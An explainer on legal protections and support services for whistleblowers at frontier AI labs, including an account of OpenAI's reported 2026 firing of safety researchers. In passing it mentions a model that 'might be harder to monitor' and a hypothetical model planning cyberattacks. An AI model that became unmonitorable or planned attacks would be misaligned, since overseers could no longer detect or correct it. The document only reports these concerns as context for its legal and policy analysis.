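New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, although METR (2026) includes such protections in its summary of what the California, New York, Illinois and EU frontier-AI laws together establish. The act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. An employee who reports a violation has to rely for protection on the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law.

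This gap matters less because section 740 is stronger than California's general law. It protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if the employer has broken no law, and it has no minimum number of victims. It also covers former employees and individual independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct.

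A New York employee normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell her supervisor before she goes to a public body. She can skip this step in some circumstances, such as when there is an imminent and serious danger or when she reasonably believes the supervisor would destroy evidence.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors and people who work for a supplier, and they can't waive its protections by agreement. If a whistleblower shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation, and her employer must prove that it had justified grounds for its actions.

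The directive applies to breaches of EU law, including conduct that obeys the wording of the rules but defeats their purpose. On paper, this makes it less useful than New York's section 740 for reporting dangers that are lawful. But the AI Act makes some dangerous releases unlawful. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them and reduce the risk. The act presumes that a model has such a risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the figure that Anthropic now recommends for California. A lab that sees a model of that size plan devastating cyberattacks, and releases it without doing anything effective about the danger, may well be breaking EU law.

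Each EU member state had to write the Whistleblower Directive into national law, so an employee relies on a national law such as France's or Ireland's, and the details vary. A researcher in San Francisco whose American employer fires her probably can't use these laws, even if the company sells the model in Paris.

The UK, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, left the EU before the directive's deadline and relies on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. The act protects a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a likely danger to someone's health or safety, or one of a few other kinds of wrongdoing. The danger does not have to involve breaking the law. If the company fires her for the disclosure, a tribunal can award uncapped compensation. The act also voids any contract term that would prevent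 a protected disclosure.

The word "likely" could still be a problem for an employee who reports the risk of a rare catastrophe. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about breaking a legal duty, an employment appeal tribunal read the word to mean more probable than not. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI model will help someone kill thousands of people could argue that this chance already endangers people. That seems right to me as ordinary English, but no court has decided the point for AI.

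### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and House members introduced a companion bill. The act would forbid employers to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise punish employees and independent contractors for reporting. According to the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, it covers reports of "AI violations" and of security lapses that could let someone, including a foreign country, steal AI technology. An AI violation means breaking a federal law related to AI or failing to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

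The U.S. Senate (2025) bill would protect a whistleblower who has only a reasonable belief in what she reports. She could report inside the company, or to regulators, the Justice Department or Congress. If her employer retaliated, she would complain to the Labor Department, and could later go to federal court. Unlike SB 53, the bill would also stop companies from using a contract signed in advance to force her into private arbitration.

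PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the bill as still in the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026.

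A federal law could also take protection away, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress replaced state rules on frontier AI with weaker national ones, Californians might lose the right to an anonymous reporting channel and the injunctions described above.

### Four cases

The table shows how each law applies to four versions of the engineer's story. In the first, she tells a regulator that the lab released a model its own tests had found dangerous, though the release broke no American law. In the second, she tells a regulator that the lab lied to investors about its tests. In the third, a self-employed tester reports that the lab broke the law. In the fourth, the engineer gives her evidence to a journalist.

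| | Lawful but dangerous release | False statement to investors | Contractor's report | Disclosure to a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, for covered employees, if the danger is catastrophic | Only if it concerns catastrophic risk or the safety framework | Probably not | No |
| California section 1102.5 | No | Yes | No, unless she is legally an employee | No |
| Federal securities law | No | Yes, if she tells the SEC | Free to tell the SEC, but protection from retaliation is uncertain | No |
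| New York section 740 | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes | Yes, for individuals | No |
| EU directive | Only if it breaches EU rules or defeats their purpose | Yes, if EU financial rules apply | Yes | Sometimes |
| UK 1998 act | Yes, if she reasonably believes it is likely to endanger someone | Yes | Usually, if she does the work personally | Sometimes |
| Federal AI bill (not law) | Yes, if the lab failed to respond appropriately | Only if it counts as an AI violation | Yes | No |

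An American employee who knows about both a danger and a lie is usually safer reporting the lie, even though the danger may be more important. This also benefits labs that say little, because if a company never promised investors anything about cyberattack tests, its staff have one fewer violation to report.

California law protects contractors poorly, and they may be the people testing a model for dangerous abilities. If a lab stops giving work to an outside tester after an unwelcome report, it can easily excuse the decision by saying that the project ended.

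American courts have been strict about disclosures to journalists. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two Boeing auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's financial controls, because the law covers reports to supervisors, federal agencies and Congress but not to the press. Federal civil servants have more freedom to speak to reporters. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government planned to remove marshals from some overnight flights during a terrorism alert.

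The UK act protects some disclosures to the press, but the worker must believe the allegation is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must have reasonable grounds for going public. Normally, she must also have already reported the problem or have good reason to fear punishment or a cover-up. The conditions are less strict for an exceptionally serious failure.

### Should the law protect warnings about lawful conduct?

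Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argued in August 2026 that Congress should act before a disaster. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after the Enron fraud and Dodd-Frank after the 2008 financial crisis, too late for insiders' warnings to prevent the harm. They say it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body, because she might not have been able to name a law that the company was about to break.

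This argument is especially strong in the case of AI. Legislators can't list every dangerous ability of a model that doesn't exist yet, and the staff who test the model will often be the first to discover such an ability. If a rule protects only reports of illegality, those staff aren't protected by it until a law covers the danger they found. A machine-learning researcher would also have to make a legal judgement that lawyers would find hard.

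Sayidali and colleagues argue that federal whistleblower law has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades without requiring a catastrophe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), for example, a federal appeals court looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. They are answering the objection that the phrase is too vague, since an employer needs to know whom it may discipline and almost any argument about a release date could become an argument about danger.

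Those factors are easier to apply to a broken bridge than to a new AI model. Experts may agree that a model-assisted attack would be terrible, yet give estimates of its probability that differ by a factor of a hundred. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that this uncertainty could make a "substantial and specific danger" hard to prove. It describes a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. Employees would no longer have to prove such a danger, but employers would find it harder to keep information confidential, since a sincere researcher could claim that belief about nearly any internal document. The existing phrase is probably better if courts count a small chance of an enormous harm as substantial.

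An employee who expects to be fired might file a safety report to protect her job. The reasonable-belief requirement should defeat an invented claim, and SB 53 lets a company discipline someone for unrelated conduct even while an injunction is in force. European laws go further. The EU directive requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information, and a British tribunal can cut compensation by up to 25% if a worker made her disclosure in bad faith. The British approach is sensible because a person with a grudge can still be right about a dangerous model. Employers still face some risk, because under the clear-and-convincing standard, a lab that fires a poor engineer for good reasons could lose if her manager never wrote them down.

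Trade secrecy is the most serious objection, and its strength depends on who receives the report. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls whistleblower protection only a partial solution because trade secrecy hides so much. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already lets someone give a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The act doesn't mention dangers that break no law, so an employee whom New York protects from being fired could still be sued for sharing the test log she attached to her warning. Congress could fix this by extending the act's immunity to confidential reports that the new AI law protects.

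Confidential reporting to an official poses little risk of helping a competitor, but publication poses more. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) proposes that the federal bill protect public disclosure when reporting has failed or is futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The amendments would also let a court issue an injunction once there is reasonable cause to believe retaliation occurred. A related proposal from AIWI would copy Rule 21F-17 and ban contracts that discourage protected reports about AI.

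SB 53 and the SEC already provide working models for the injunction and the contract rule. Protecting publication is harder because someone has to decide when official reporting has failed. The EU directive sets a deadline for authorities to respond, so an employee knows how long she must wait before going public. Without a similar deadline in the American bill, she would have to guess, and a court would decide whether she had guessed correctly after she had lost her job.

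## Who helps people who raise concerns about AI labs?

A few nonprofits help AI lab employees decide whether to report a concern, and support them if they do. Most of these groups have no AI specialists on staff. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) tries to make up for this by finding technical experts and referring people to lawyers. AIWI says it began in early 2024 as OAISIS and is a small project, run partly by volunteers and hosted by Whistleblower-Netzwerk.

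Many insiders don't know that this help exists. AIWI's *Contact Hub*, a directory of support organisations, reports that people often think they can turn only to a journalist or a lawyer, even when they are already filing a disclosure.

### Legal advice and confidentiality

Suppose the engineer who noticed the skipped cyberattack test hasn't told anyone yet. She should probably speak to a lawyer first, because lawyer-client privilege generally stops a court from forcing either of them to reveal what they told each other in confidence for legal advice. The privilege usually covers a first consultation, even if the lawyer never takes the case.

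Attorney-client privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the company's lawyers could still ask a whistleblower under oath whether she copied a test log. She can lose the privilege by forwarding her lawyer's advice to a friend.

Other helpers can't offer the same protection. AIWI warns that conversations with its staff are not privileged and could come out in legal proceedings, so it asks people to leave out the details of their concern. The risk is realistic, since OpenAI has subpoenaed nonprofit critics, according to AIWI's review of whistleblowing cases. AIWI's *Get help with your legal fees* lists three organisations that offer privileged consultations: Psst, The Signals Network and LASST (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology). A lawyer can also bring in a technical expert under the same privilege.

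Contacting a support group can itself breach a non-disclosure agreement. Privilege limits what a court can make people reveal, but it doesn't change what the engineer promised her employer. Under a typical agreement, a charity caseworker is as much an outsider as a journalist. SB 53 doesn't list charities among its protected recipients. If the engineer sends a caseworker the test log, she may break her contract and gain no legal protection.

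A lawyer is a safer recipient, although federal trade-secret law protects the disclosure only if its purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. The engineer can usually explain her job, what she has signed and the general kind of problem without revealing a secret. AIWI's *LASST*, a guide to LASST's legal fund, tells people to leave anything that might breach an employer's confidentiality out of their first message. Psst asks for details of the concern through an encrypted form that only its legal team can open, but it doesn't want documents at that stage, according to AIWI's *Psst.org*. LASST's rule is more cautious, and the engineer loses little by following it because the lawyer can ask for more later.

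OpenAI's old exit agreement barred signatories from acknowledging that it existed, so a former employee could have broken it by asking a support group whether it was enforceable. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. The report found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced. Free legal advice can tell employees whether an agreement is enforceable, but only if they seek it.

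All three legal-support groups tell people not to use a work email account, device or network. One reason, described in AIWI's case review, is that OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, email and documents. The team reportedly used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal communications and find out who had seen the information.

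In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited AI workers to report unsafe conduct through a confidential portal (Laguerre, 2026, *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*). The officials who read those reports work for the state, and their interests can differ from the employee's. AIWI argues that agency staff can't guarantee anonymity the way a whistleblower's own lawyer can.

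### An expert opinion without naming the lab

The engineer may not be sure that the skipped test matters. AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes a service that lets her ask outside experts without naming her employer or revealing anything confidential:

1. She opens a form through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, and submits a general question. She receives a code for logging back in, because AIWI stores no email addresses.
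2. AIWI's staff refine the question with her, in an anonymous call if she agrees, and they decide together which experts to approach.
3. The experts see the question only after they accept confidentiality terms. AIWI passes their answers and any follow-up questions back and forth, which can take several weeks.
4. If she is still worried, AIWI can connect her with a legal support group. It deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

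AIWI gives the example of Tom, a fictional employee whose lab doesn't publish its test results. Tom first asks whether his lab should publish them. AIWI helps him turn this into questions about which factors should decide the matter, when a lab would be right not to publish, and what leading labs have done before. Experts answer these questions without ever seeing the facts of his case, and Tom applies the answers himself.

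The engineer could ask when a lab can reasonably release a model without repeating a cyberattack test. An expert might reply that this is reasonable if the new model is a minor update to one the lab has already tested. The engineer would know whether her lab's model was a minor update and, if so, might decide that she had nothing to report.

The service works less well for unusual concerns. AIWI tells users to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could identify them. For a rare technical problem, any question specific enough to get a useful answer may also identify the person asking. AIWI doesn't guarantee that it will find an expert, that the expert will be right, or that the user will remain anonymous. Experts may let a question inform their own research, as long as they don't reveal where they got the idea.

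### Holding reports until others match

An employee may have only part of the story and may not want to be the first to speak. Psst, a nonprofit, tries to solve both problems by holding an employee's report until a colleague makes a similar one. It began accepting submissions in January 2025, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR, 2025). One of its three founders, Jennifer Gibson, was previously legal director of The Signals Network.

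*Selfhood in the Shadows*, from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, describes how Psst's digital safe, which the lab helped design, is meant to work. The system first verifies that a report comes from a real insider, then stores it encrypted so that nobody can read it. Once enough people have submitted reports about the same subject at the same company, the system unlocks them all for review.

TIME reported that, at least at first, Gibson matched Psst's reports by reading them herself. She had sketched a version in which secure language models would do the matching, so that even she would see nothing until there was a match. If Gibson reads the reports, a depositor has to trust her as well as the encryption. That may be acceptable, since she is a lawyer with a duty of confidentiality, but it differs from a promise that nobody can read the report.

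Matching is also slow when few people know about a problem. If five people know about the skipped test and the other four keep quiet, the engineer's report could sit in the safe for years while the model is on sale. She can avoid this by ticking a box to request an immediate consultation with a Psst lawyer. A match doesn't prove the allegation, because two employees may have heard the same rumour in the same meeting. Lawyers still have to find out what each of them saw.

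### Lawyers, money and the press

The organisations differ in whom they accept and what they can pay for. Most details in this table come from AIWI's directory and guides, which don't name the groups' donors. An insider may want to ask about donors, particularly if a rival lab or its investors could be among them.

| | Whom it helps | Charges and known funding | Published caseload | Main limits |
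|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIWI | People working on frontier AI | Free; donors not named | None found | Not privileged; refers people elsewhere for legal advice |
| Psst | Current and former tech workers, worldwide | Free; donors not named | None found | Only five employees in August 2025 |
| LASST | AI insiders, including contractors, and their supporters | Free; donors not named | None found | US legal matters and legal costs only |
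| The Signals Network | Whistleblowers in tech and several other sectors, worldwide | Free; donors not named | About 40 cases in a year, a third of them in tech | No long-term living costs |
| Whistleblower Aid | Insiders in big tech, government and national security | Free, except for a small share of any SEC award | About half its cases are in tech; no total found | Mainly US; works with other lawyers abroad |
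| Government Accountability Project | Government and corporate whistleblowers | Reduced rates, some free work; public donations | More than 8,000 people in over 40 years | US only; may charge |
| National Whistleblower Center | Whistleblowers in any industry | Public donations | None found | Offers guides and a lawyer directory |

The caseload figures show experience but not how likely these groups are to accept a case or win it. AIWI says that Tom Devine, the Government Accountability Project's legal director, has been undefeated since 2006, but a lawyer's record depends partly on which cases they take. Whistleblower Aid has the best-known technology clients on the list. It represented Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents, and Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former security chief.

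A retaliation case commonly costs between $20,000 and $200,000 in legal fees, according to AIWI. Whistleblowers' incomes also fall by an average of 7% to 10% a year. Some lawyers work on contingency, taking a share of any money the client wins and nothing if she loses. Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* reported that lawyers in Psst's network work either for free or on contingency. Contingency suits reports of investor fraud, for which the SEC may pay the employee an award, much better than warnings about dangers that break no law, for which there may be no award to share.

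Grants can cover some of these cases. LASST pays for lawyers, court costs and technical consultants, but prefers to pay after the client has incurred the expense. It doesn't pay for rent, security, therapy or press advice. Psst and The Signals Network can pay for all four. AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)* lists an application time of one to two days. An employee can combine grants, for example by having LASST pay her lawyer and another fund help with her rent.

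Funds that consider a person's assets, as The Signals Network's does, may be a poor fit for lab employees. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Someone with millions of dollars in shares she can't sell may look rich on an application and still struggle to pay a lawyer. According to AIWI, Daniel Kokotajlo risked equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. LASST doesn't ask whistleblowers to prove financial need.

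Psst and The Signals Network also help people deal with journalists. An adviser can warn a source which details would identify her and prepare her for an interview. She also needs legal advice before the interview, because American law rarely protects disclosures to the press. SecureDrop, run by the Freedom of the Press Foundation, lets sources contact journalists anonymously, but the journalist who receives the material is not the source's adviser.

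Several support groups also campaign. AIWI's Karl Koch, Psst co-founder Amber Scorah and a third writer wrote the October 2026 opinion piece criticising OpenAI's dismissals, and the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* urges Congress to pass the federal bill. A dramatic public case can help a campaign even when the employee would be better off having the problem corrected quietly. AIWI promises to take no action without a person's consent and says that support groups never require anyone to make a disclosure. Campaigning can also bring legal threats against the groups. Koch told Transformer that an AI company, which he declined to name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

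Help doesn't guarantee a good outcome. AIWI examined more than 70 cases from AI and large technology companies and published 22, six of them involving named people. Of the six, three are known to have had legal support, though others may have had it privately. Three of the six founded organisations, one still works for the company they criticised, and another, Lukasz Krupski, remains unemployed after reporting safety problems at Tesla, winning two legal cases and receiving about £10,000. AIWI found that every named case led to some change at the company. This is weak evidence about whistleblowing in general, because complaints that changed nothing are less likely to become well known, and AIWI didn't ask the companies for their accounts.

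### What insiders know and trust

There is little public evidence on whether lab employees know about these routes. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal from AIWI's campaign for published policies, draws on interviews with current and former frontier lab staff. It reports that many don't know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One interviewee said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". These remarks are plausible, but they can't show how common such views are, and people who agree to speak to a whistleblowing group may be unusually worried.

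AIWI has since developed a survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It has a five-minute core section and an optional ten-minute extension. The questions cover what concerns employees could raise, what stops them and which reporting channels they know about. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

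The survey shows how hard it is to earn insiders' trust. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI needs other ways to exclude impostors, such as questions that only lab staff could answer. AIWI promises it collects no metadata (information such as when and how someone responds), but elsewhere on the same page it says it monitors metadata on survey completion to check that respondents are genuine. It may mean two different kinds of data, but a security researcher deciding whether to take part would want to know which kind AIWI collects.

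Older cases give a rough idea of what discourages people from reporting. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act each appeared in 40% to 80% of the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied. The people in these cases all eventually reported, so the figures are weak evidence about employees who never did. Reports were anonymous in only 13% of these cases, compared with 16 of the 22 that AIWI published. AI insiders may be more cautious, but the difference may also arise because AIWI searched specifically for recent anonymous disclosures to journalists.

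### Health and isolation

The research on whistleblowers' mental health covers other industries and uses small samples. *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers* (Van der Velden et al., 2019) compared 27 Dutch whistleblowers with other groups, including the general population. About 85% had severe or very severe symptoms of at least one kind, such as anxiety, depression, distrust of other people or poor sleep, and about 48% had symptoms at a clinical level. These problems were much more common among the whistleblowers than in the general population.

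An earlier survey by Lennane (1993), *"Whistleblowing": a health issue*, covered 35 people who had contacted the support group Whistleblowers Australia. For 29 of them, victimisation began immediately after their first internal complaint. Only ten had a full-time job when surveyed. Seven had lost a long-term relationship, and colleagues had given only modest support. Seventeen had considered suicide.

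Neither study can show how often whistleblowing damages health. People who contact a support group are more likely to be in difficulty than those whose manager fixed the problem, and neither study measured participants' health before they reported. The studies also can't separate the effects of speaking up from those of losing a job or fighting a long legal case. Most people who think about suicide do not die by it. Findings about a group can't explain any one person's death, so an investigator has to work from the evidence in that case.

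The findings justify offering care early, including to people who seem to be coping. Psst and The Signals Network can pay for therapy, and Whistleblower-Netzwerk offers psychological support in Germany. The Signals Network also offers peer support, which may help someone who can't discuss her work with friends. American courts generally protect what a patient tells a therapist, but an employee who sues for emotional distress may have to hand over her treatment records, so she should ask her lawyer about this risk before making that claim. Anyone in the United States who is struggling or thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour.

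### People who get less help

Losing a job can also mean losing the right to stay in the United States. A worker on an H-1B, a visa for skilled foreign staff, generally has up to 60 days after the job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave, while a retaliation case can take years. Ganz and Koch propose letting such workers stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that the conduct they disclosed took place. Congress has not passed such a protection, and a support group can pay for a lawyer but can't extend a visa. None of the three funds lists immigration advice among the costs it covers, though LASST considers any legal expense connected to good-faith whistleblowing.

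Support groups serve contractors better than the law does. LASST explicitly accepts them, and The Signals Network has no employment requirement. But an outside tester who depends on a lab's goodwill can lose access to its models without losing a job. Sayidali and colleagues note that the federal proposals leave out unpaid academics and volunteer testers, whose accounts a lab can suspend under its terms of service. A grant would help such a tester pay for legal advice, but the lawyer might have no retaliation claim to bring.

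Psst and The Signals Network accept people worldwide, but AIWI's directory lists no organisation that specialises in Asia, Africa or Latin America. An employee in one of those regions may get a grant and secure advice from abroad but still need a local lawyer who understands both whistleblowing and AI. Staff at Chinese labs probably have little support inside their companies either. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba between 0 and 0.5 out of 10, although missing information may explain part of those scores, as it does xAI's.

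## How are disputed dismissals at AI labs decided?

An employee who claims that an AI lab fired her in retaliation has to show the court that her report contributed to the dismissal. Showing that the dismissal was unfair isn't enough, since a company can usually fire an at-will employee for a poor reason or for none.

### What each side has to prove

Suppose the engineer who reported the skipped cyberattack test sues after the lab fires her. She has to prove the same four things that OSHA looks for: she made a protected disclosure, the company knew about it, the company acted against her, and the action was linked to the disclosure.

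A dated message to the right recipient usually proves that an employee made a disclosure. Proving that the manager who fired her knew about it can be harder, and a manager who had never heard of the report can't have fired her for it. Using the anonymous hotline protects her at work but makes her case harder to prove, because she needs evidence that somebody guessed she was the source. She can still win if a supervisor who knew about the report persuaded an executive who didn't know about it to fire her. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court accepted this kind of argument from a hospital technician whose supervisors resented his army reserve duty, although someone else decided to fire him.

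Dismissal clearly counts as action against an employee. Someone who resigns generally has to show that the company made her job so intolerable that a reasonable person would have left. A researcher who quits over a lab's general direction can rarely show that.

The next step depends on the law the employee brings her claim under. In many federal employment cases, courts follow *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). Once the employee has presented enough evidence to suggest retaliation, the company must give a legitimate reason for the dismissal, such as poor performance, and offer some evidence for it. It doesn't have to convince the court that this was the real reason. The employee has to prove that it is a pretext, a false reason given to hide the real one.

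Under California's whistleblower laws and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. An older test is harder on employees because it requires them to show that the company's stated reason was a pretext, and the choice of test can decide a case. Wallen Lawson, who worked for the paint company PPG, said his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong colour so that PPG wouldn't have to buy it back from a shop. He reported this to the ethics hotline, and PPG later fired him, citing poor performance. A federal judge applied the older test and rejected his whistleblower claim because he hadn't shown pretext. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court ruled that the state's whistleblower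 law didn't require him to show it.

Evidence of pretext still helps the engineer under the California test, because it weakens the lab's proof. The engineer's lawyer would look for an explanation that changed over time, a colleague who did the same thing and kept his job, a good performance review from the month before the report, or skipped steps in the lab's usual disciplinary process.

A mistaken reason isn't necessarily a pretext. If the lab fired the engineer because it sincerely but wrongly concluded that she had leaked a document, the firing may have been unfair but not retaliatory. Even if the firing was retaliatory, she can lose part of her compensation if the lab later discovers real misconduct. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), an age discrimination case, an employee who feared for her job had secretly copied confidential papers. The Supreme Court let her sue but held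 that she generally couldn't get her job back, and that her back pay should normally stop on the date the company found out about the copying. An engineer who takes test logs home to protect herself runs a similar risk.

### OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

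OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After they published an open letter on October 8, the company replied on X that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It called their conduct a significant breach of trust.

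An OpenAI spokesperson alleged a "pattern of misconduct" by the three researchers that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarises reporting by TechCrunch and CNBC, adds that OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken. The company also gave TechCrunch an internal memo, attributed to a research leader, that praised the researchers' safety work and denied that OpenAI fires people for raising concerns.

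In their four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisory groups, the dismissed employees denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site that had reported on September 1 that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, might be harder to monitor. They also said their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to admit outside safety auditors, as it had promised, and to keep its models "monitorable", meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice when it misbehaves. OpenAI says it agrees with those recommendations.

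Each of them also answered the company separately.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In the letter, he also says he believed he was following OpenAI's policies and norms, while the company was still writing some of those policies.

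Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. The letter says that OpenAI executives and board members supported this work, that he kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Koch and his co-authors write in their opinion piece that, according to Balesni, OpenAI said it had lost trust in him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Balesni believes the company put its short-term corporate interests ahead of safety.

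Wang says OpenAI gave a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department didn't remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. She says she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive "within minutes".

More details emerged later that month. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, according to Constantin. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story reprinted in the Hindustan Times, reported that the three had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. The researchers say they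 never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side. Someone leaking secrets would want them, but so would a security-conscious researcher who uses them in every chat. If the messages are gone, the phones can't show what they contained. Using them would matter more if OpenAI had a clear rule against them for work conversations, or if the researchers had kept using them after they had reason to expect a lawsuit.

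The letter, the researchers' posts and OpenAI's statements are public, but the company's investigation is not. Members of Congress asked OpenAI to explain by November 13 what the three researchers had shared and with whom, but OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly. None of the researchers appears to have sued by early December 2026, and no outside body seems to have published a finding about the dismissals.

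### Would the three have a retaliation claim?

In most retaliation cases, the hard part is showing that the report led to the dismissal. Korbak and Balesni might find this fairly easy, because both say OpenAI named their contact with outsiders as the reason. A court could also question the head of safety about what he or she told Korbak. But Korbak and Balesni would still have to show that the law protected their contact with outsiders.

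Whistleblower law probably didn't protect the three people OpenAI dismissed. In a post quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who favours a federal AI whistleblower law, said he had no firm opinion on the dismissals because he didn't know what the three had shared or with whom. He said California law generally protects disclosures to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company. But he knew of no law protecting disclosures to an outside safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

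Korbak could reply that telling METR was like telling an internal investigator, because OpenAI had appointed METR to investigate. The wording of section 1102.5 and SB 53 counts against this argument, because METR's staff are neither his bosses nor his colleagues.

Balesni may have a better argument if he also warned his managers. SB 53 could protect him if he told them that an unmonitorable model posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, had reasonable cause to believe it, and can show that the warning contributed to his dismissal. Press accounts of the letter describe his work on monitorability but mention no such warning.

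Wang's explanation would be the easiest to check, because an IT request, an access log and a message to the executive should all be dated. If those records support her, OpenAI's reason for dismissing her would look harsh, particularly if other employees have opened the wrong email and kept their jobs. But a whistleblower claim would still require a protected disclosure of her own. CNBC reported that all three had posted on X in September, either calling for labs to slow frontier development or raising safety concerns, and California's whistleblower laws don't cover public posts. She might have a stronger claim under a separate state law that bars employers from controlling workers' political activity.

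Section 1102.5 also forbids a company from punishing an employee because it believes she may go to the government. California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in the same week as the dismissals, as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. The case could therefore change if an internal message showed that managers feared one of the three would talk to investigators about a suspected violation. Nobody has published such a message or alleged that one exists.

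### When does talking to an evaluator become a leak?

A third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that a lab allows to test its models or review its safety evidence, can't do much without information from staff. The lab normally decides what the evaluator may see, but staff who answer the evaluator's questions have to make many smaller decisions about what to share, often quickly and in conversation.

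Suppose METR asks a researcher why a monitoring system missed the start of a break-in, and he explains how the system works because he can't answer properly otherwise. He has done his job if the lab agreed to give METR that information, but if the agreement covers only the incident logs, he has disclosed a secret, even though METR needed the answer and may have promised to keep it confidential. In an emergency, he may have to answer without ever having seen the agreement.

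Redwood's role makes the Signal chats even harder to judge. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access for six days, according to Nolan. Discussing the incident with a Redwood researcher could have been part of the authorised work during that period but a breach of OpenAI's rules a month later. The reported facts don't establish when the chats took place or what they covered. Nolan also cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information in OpenAI's investigation concerned the architecture of its infrastructure, which could be valuable to a competitor or a hacker.

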